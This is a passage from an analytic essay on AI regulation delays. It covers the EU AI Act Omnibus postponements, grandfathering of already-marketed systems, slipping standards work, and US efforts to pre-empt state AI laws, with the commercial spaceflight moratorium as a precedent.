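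The most serious objection is that systems sold before the new dates can avoid the high-risk duties. Under Article 111 of the Act, the duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after they begin. The European Parliament and Council explained in the Omnibus that a company that has lawfully sold a single unit before the date can keep selling the same model without meeting the duties, as long as the design stays the same.

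A recruitment program that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore still be sold to new customers in 2032 without ever having met the requirements. The original Act contained the same exemption, but the Omnibus extended it to products released over 16 more months, so the pause can leave some systems permanently exempt. The exemption also gives companies a reason to rush products to market before December 2027 and then avoid improving them much.

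The damage is limited because software companies usually update their products, and a significant change makes a product subject to the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed, so police forces and welfare offices cannot rely on exempt systems forever, but private employers and banks can keep using them indefinitely if they are not significantly changed.

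Legislators could have avoided most of this by delaying the duties but exempting only systems sold before the original date of August 2026. They did something similar for AI-generated content. Providers whose systems were already on the market got four extra months before they had to start marking it.

### Whether a delay improves the law

The law professor Thibault Schrepel shares Erixon's doubt that a delay improves a law. In *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act*, published in The Regulatory Review, he replies to Draghi that pauses expose a law's design flaws rather than fix them. Because ChatGPT disrupted the Act's original scheme, he thinks no definition written in 2025 can be relied on to fit the technology of 2027.

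His remedy is to have the law require measurement of its own effects. Companies would report the data in machine-readable form. Legislators would set thresholds in advance, such as a number of reported incidents or a level of compliance costs for small companies. If the figures passed a threshold, the EU would have to revise the law.

Schrepel's proposal exposes a weakness in Draghi's. Nobody can measure what a rule costs, or how much harm it prevents, while no company has to comply with it, so legislators would learn little about the drawbacks of the high-risk rules by pausing them. Under Schrepel's proposal, however, someone would have to check the companies' figures, because companies that want weaker rules would have a reason to report high costs.

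The Omnibus also postponed the deadline for each country to have a regulatory sandbox running, from August 2026 to August 2027. In a sandbox, companies develop and test a system under official supervision before selling it. Regulators could still learn something from the sandboxes before the high-risk duties begin, but the new deadline is four months before the first of those duties apply.

Legislators changed some of the rules as well as the dates. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not normally count as high-risk. Small companies can use simpler documents. Machinery makers will mostly follow the EU's machinery law instead of the Act, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028.

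Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, finds these changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only gained time. That is fair for uses such as recruitment and credit, where companies will face nearly the same requirements in December 2027 as they would have in August 2026, but too harsh for machinery, where manufacturers no longer have to follow two overlapping sets of rules. The Omnibus also did little to address Mazzini's criticism that legislators wrote parts of the Act too hastily, since it left the main duties for general-purpose models unchanged.

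### Who has to do what before the new dates

A delay can still be worthwhile if people use it to make the existing rules workable. The Omnibus assigns several tasks to the extra time:

| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Publish guidelines on combining the Act with product-safety laws | 1 August 2027 |
| Commission | Specify which of the Act's requirements manufacturers can skip because a product law already gives equal protection | 2 August 2027 |
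| National governments | Have at least one regulatory sandbox running | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission | Publish guidance and a template for monitoring systems after sale | 2 September 2027 |
| Bodies that check products under other EU laws | Apply for approval under the AI Act | 28 January 2028 |
| CEN and CENELEC | Finish the standards | None in the Omnibus |

The most important task, putting the Commission's support measures in place, has no deadline. The European Parliament and Council wrote in the preamble that the measures should be ready "in due time", but a preamble creates no duty, and they set no penalty for failure. Some deadlines for other tasks are late for companies that need the results. A company that waits for the monitoring template will have three months to use it before the first duties begin.

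### The standards in late 2026

One standard, on quality management, was ready by the autumn. It covers how a company organises, documents and controls the development of its AI systems. A company can use it to organise its work, but still has no harmonised standard for deciding whether a system is accurate, secure or fair enough. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), which announced the standard's publication in July, therefore exaggerated considerably in declaring that it "changes everything". The standard took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

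The other standards were still in development in October, according to the European Parliament's research service. Luxembourg's official standards portal lists the drafts in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). A comparison with the plans that ETUC reported in December 2025 shows how much the work has slipped:

| Subject | Position or plan in December 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
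| Quality management | Consultation to close in January 2026 | In legal effect since October |
| Risk management | Draft to be finished by mid-December | German consultation from September to November |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Consultation on a single draft to start in January 2026 | Split into three drafts, all in development |
| Datasets and bias | Working drafts expected by early 2026 | In development |
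| Cybersecurity | Drafters rewriting the text | In development |
| Conformity assessment | Consultation to start by February 2026 | In development |

The quality-management standard took legal effect 265 days after its consultation closed on 22 January 2026, which gives a rough idea of how long the remaining steps take. *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, gives 11 November as the end of the German consultation on the risk-management draft. At the same pace, that standard would take effect in early August 2027, and companies would have about four months to apply it before the December date. Any standard whose consultation closes after mid-March 2027 would miss that date.

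The estimate is based on a single example. Later standards could go faster now that the committee and the Commission have been through the process once, but their subjects are harder. Companies can also start preparing from a draft, though the text may change.

Outsiders cannot easily follow the work on the standards. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission has refused to publish the standards committee's minutes, citing data protection and copyright. She also asked whether the Commission would write common specifications if the standards proved deficient. In November 2026, she called on the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Greater openness would help people judge whether a draft is late because the subject is difficult or because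 some participants are in no hurry.

If the standards are late again, the EU will have little time to react. The Omnibus took just over eight months to go from proposal to law. At that speed, the Commission would have to propose another postponement by late March 2027, before it could know whether most of the standards would be ready. Starting on common specifications now would be safer, because companies would then have something to follow in December 2027 even if CEN and CENELEC missed another deadline.

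## The attempt to halt state AI laws in the United States

In May 2025, while European companies were asking the EU to postpone its AI rules, the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1, and the Trump administration has since tried to achieve something similar without Congress.

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. This is called pre-emption. When Congress pre-empts state rules, it usually does so while setting federal ones. The federal rules can be a ceiling, which states may not exceed, or a floor, which they may exceed but not undercut. The House proposal was unusual because it contained no federal rules to replace the state ones. It would have paused regulation only by the states,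 since Congress could still have passed AI laws at any time.

### The idea of a learning period

The proposal grew out of an idea that Adam Thierer promoted at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government. In testimony to Congress in June 2024, Thierer (2024) recommended a "learning period moratorium" on burdensome new AI rules. He developed the case in comments to a House working group in April 2025. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) wrote that Congress should ideally pre-empt state barriers to AI comprehensively, but he doubted that it could agree on a national framework. He suggested a temporary halt to certain new federal, state and local rules as a way round this.

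He expected that companies, especially small ones and developers of open-source models, would have "breathing space" to grow, and that policymakers would have time to find out which problems needed regulation. Meanwhile, existing laws on consumer protection, civil rights and product recalls would still apply to AI.

A halt would provide breathing space but would not guarantee any learning. Thierer did not suggest how long the halt should last, who should gather the evidence or what findings would justify ending it. A halt to state laws would also remove a source of evidence, because researchers can compare states that have a rule with states that do not. Draghi's proposal to pause the EU's rules for high-risk AI had much the same weakness.

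Thierer offered two precedents, both of which proved less temporary than they first appeared. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from imposing certain taxes on internet access and online commerce, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. The other precedent halted safety regulation of commercial spaceflight, which makes it closer to what he proposed for AI.

### The spaceflight precedent

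The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act became law on 23 December 2004. It barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses private launches, from regulating spacecraft design and operation to protect the people on board. The FAA could still regulate to protect everyone else, and it could restrict a design or practice that had seriously injured someone or nearly done so. The FAA's *Human Space Flight* explains that operators must tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the craft as safe.

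The bar was meant to last eight years. The amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements* show that Congress has extended it eight times:

| Law enacted | Bar to end on | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2004 | 23 December 2012 | 8 years |
| 14 February 2012 | 1 October 2015 | 2 years 9 months |
| 30 September 2015 | 1 April 2016 | 6 months |
| 25 November 2015 | 1 October 2023 | 7 years 6 months |
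| 30 September 2023 | 1 January 2024 | 3 months |
| 26 December 2023 | 9 March 2024 | 10 weeks |
| 8 March 2024 | 11 May 2024 | 9 weeks |
| 16 May 2024 | 1 January 2025 | Nearly 8 months |
| 23 December 2024 | 1 January 2028 | 3 years |

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) gives the bar's first end date as 1 October 2012, but the original law set it at eight years from enactment. According to the dates in the Code, the bar lapsed for five days in May 2024, which was too short for the FAA to act. If Congress lets it end in 2028, it will have lasted 23 years.

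Congress had a good reason for the early extensions. SpaceNews reported that there had been so few flights that regulators had little experience on which to base rules. Activity later picked up, from one commercial operation with people on board in 2020 to 12 in 2023, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office.

The FAA had licensed or permitted 51 crewed missions by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The only fatal one was a 2014 test flight in which Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo crashed, killing one crew member and injuring another. The FAA could have responded with a new rule but did not, and the accident investigators had not recommended one.

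That is one catastrophic failure in 36 suborbital flights, or 2.8 per cent, but a rate based on one accident is very uncertain. NASA requires spacecraft that carry its astronauts to have a calculated risk of losing the crew of no more than 1 in 270. Suppose that regulators wanted to confirm that figure from flights alone. If the true risk were 1 in 270, the chance of n flights in a row without a fatal accident would be

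(1 − 1/270)^n

This falls to 5 per cent only when n reaches about 807. At the 2023 rate of 12 flights a year, regulators would need 67 years without an accident to be reasonably confident. A learning period that continues until the accident record settles the question could therefore last for decades.

In 2015 Congress gave the FAA more specific tasks: to report on the industry's voluntary safety standards, propose measures of readiness for regulation, plan the transition and commission an independent review. The FAA published its measures of readiness in 2017. The research organisation RAND, which carried out the review, concluded in 2023 that the measures were too vague for a scientifically valid assessment and had no targets.

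RAND did not find that the bar had helped the industry develop standards, and it recommended letting the bar expire. The FAA also thought it should expire, and suggested that the lack of rules might be one reason there were so few standards. COMSTAC, the FAA's industry advisory committee, disagreed that the industry was ready and thought regulation should wait until flights were routine, which it said could take decades. A SpaceX executive warned that premature rules could freeze the technology at an early stage.

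Congress extended the bar five more times after RAND's review. The last of these extensions added three years without asking for any new reports.

The FAA did most of the work expected of it, and the independent reviewer said the learning period should end, but Congress continued it. The industry grew while the bar was in place, though nobody can say how much it would have grown otherwise. But the precedent is poor evidence that legislators use such a period to learn and then act on the results. The bar also allowed a risk mainly to people who had agreed to it in writing, unlike a job applicant rejected by a faulty program or a person shown in a deepfake.

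### From the House to the Senate

House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. The original text, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

The House revised the clause and passed the bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. According to the privacy association IAPP, the new version of the clause covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" systems that had entered interstate commerce, and it exempted laws with criminal penalties. The reference to interstate commerce narrowed the clause very little, since companies sell most AI systems across state lines.

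Thierer had proposed limiting new AI rules at every level of government. The House clause placed no limit on federal rules, but it would have stopped states from enforcing existing AI laws as well as new ones. Thierer still supported it. In R Street Institute's *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, he pointed out that states could still pass rules that applied to all technologies alike.

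Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets a bill pass by a simple majority but requires its provisions to affect the budget. On 5 June the Commerce Committee published a version that tied the moratorium to $500 million of new federal broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. This would have given states a financial reason to suspend their AI laws.

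Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, then negotiated a compromise with the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, that would have cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted some state laws on children's online safety. Blackburn soon withdrew her support, arguing that Congress should pass its own protections for children before blocking the states'. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reported that an amendment from Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell to remove the moratorium signalled that the compromise had failed. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, and Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on 4 July, according to Inside Privacy.

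The 99-1 vote makes opposition to the moratorium look stronger than it was. Once the compromise collapsed, supporters had little to gain by defending a clause that was certain to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the moratorium as the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and reported that the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it.

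### The case for the moratorium

Supporters mainly worried that state laws would conflict. Thierer counted more than 900 AI-related bills introduced in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in the whole of 2024. These totals exaggerate the burden, because most bills never pass. Reason put the number of state AI laws in force at nearly 100. But conflicts between even a few laws can be expensive, and Thierer found that state bills used terms such as "high-risk" and "consequential decisions" inconsistently, and that some bills defined AI itself differently from others.

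Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, signed his state's AI Act in 2024 but asked Congress for a national approach. A year later, his spokesman told IAPP that Polis generally supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws "to give Congress a chance to figure this out".

Thierer thought a patchwork would hurt small firms most because, unlike large ones, they cannot afford to keep track of so many laws. This is a good argument against varied rules on recruitment software, which many small companies make or use. It is less convincing against rules on frontier models, which Thierer thought a moratorium should block at a minimum. His example was California's SB 1047, a bill on large models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Few start-ups can afford to train such models, though some depend on open-source ones that a large developer might stop releasing.

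The other main argument was competition with China. Thierer told a House committee that American companies risked being squeezed between European rules and those of states such as California, which would undercut efforts to stay ahead. But China's early rules on chatbots did not keep its companies off the market. China does have the advantage of one national set of rules instead of 50. Congress could give American companies the same through a federal law, without leaving a ten-year gap in regulation.

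### The case against it

Opponents' main objection was that there was no federal law to replace the state ones, CNN (2025) reported. Supporters wanted to give Congress time to write one, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025), but the House clause did not require Congress to do so. Congress had still not passed a general AI law, and Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 1047, told his followers that it was "quite capable of failing to act" while stopping others from acting, Fortune (2025) reported.

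A ten-year halt would probably have made a federal law less likely. Companies that face many different state rules have a reason to support a single national law. If the states could not enforce their rules, the companies would lose little by opposing federal rules.

The halt would also have suspended existing protections. Fortune reported that half the states had laws on deepfakes in political campaigns. The exemption for criminal penalties would have preserved some protections, but states could not have enforced others through fines or civil lawsuits. The Markup (2025) reported that several Republicans opposed the measure because they feared it would endanger jobs, infringe on states' rights and let deepfakes spread.

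The states would also have lost the chance to experiment. A bad state law does less damage than a bad national one, and other states can learn from it. Collingridge's advice also supports such experiments. The argument is weaker when a large state such as California regulates AI models themselves, because a developer would usually rather change a model for everyone than make a special version for one state.

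### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). It also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous", much as the Senate committee had tried to do.

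The order did not cancel any state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to do that. A president can direct federal lawyers and influence some spending, but a state law remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. The administration therefore still needed Congress, and in a framework published on 20 March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

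On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, asked for comments on another approach, a draft policy statement that federal law implicitly overrides a state law such as Colorado's to the extent that the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency had no authority to pre-empt state law. The FTC's position is difficult to defend because Congress has passed no general AI law that Colorado's could conflict with, so the agency would have to rely on older laws that do not mention AI.

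The first big dispute was in Colorado, where xAI and the Justice Department sued over the 2024 act. The state replaced the act before any court ruled, with a new law that Governor Polis signed on 14 May 2026. The new law relies mainly on notifying the people affected, and EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The lawsuits may have led Colorado to weaken its law, but they cannot be the only reason, because Polis had worried about the act ever since he signed it. The episode also shows that state legislators can revise a law they regret without a federal moratorium. By late November 2026, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling on whether the administration could override state AI laws.

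### Shorter and narrower proposals in Congress

In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that it would also make existing federal AI programmes permanent in law. The draft covered only state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), so states could have continued to regulate how people use AI.

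In return, the draft would have required OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats still rejected it within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

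Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower still. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set conditions for their own purchases. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would remain in force.

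A federal floor would remove the most serious objection to pre-emption, but courts or regulators would have to decide which law was more protective. For example, if federal law made developers report ten kinds of incident within a week, and a state made them report only five kinds but within a day, the state law would be stricter about time and weaker about coverage. Each side could then claim that its rule was more protective.

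By early December 2026 Congress had not passed any of these proposals, and the states could still enforce their AI laws. Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that a broad moratorium had become less likely because Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January.

### Ten years or three

The difference between these halts is easier to judge with the sum from the debate over the EU's AI Act, which sets the gain from a better rule against the harm done while waiting. At best, legislators would learn enough to be sure of avoiding a bad rule. The longest wait, in years, that could possibly pay is therefore

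t = p × L / h

where p is the chance that a rule made now is bad, L is the cost of a bad rule and h is the yearly harm without any rule. With the same invented figures as before (p = 0.5, L = 100 and h = 12), this is about four years. Three years could be worthwhile if legislators learned a great deal, but ten could not, however much they learned. For a ten-year wait to pay, h would have to be below 5. That is a bold assumption about a technology whose future nobody could describe. ChatGPT was only two and a half years old when the House voted, and the moratorium would have lasted until 2035.

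The June 2026 draft was the better design for other reasons too. It halted fewer laws, and the audits would have produced evidence about the companies that states could not regulate. A long halt has one advantage, which is that companies can plan investments around it, but a lasting federal law could give them the same certainty and would also protect the public.

Congress showed with spaceflight that an end date and an assigned task are not enough. It postponed the end date eight times and ignored the result of the review it had ordered. A three-year halt to state AI laws would need a stronger safeguard, such as a clause ending it early if the audits did not take place. A later Congress could repeal that clause, but its members would have to vote openly to keep blocking state laws even though the work meant to justify the halt had not been done.
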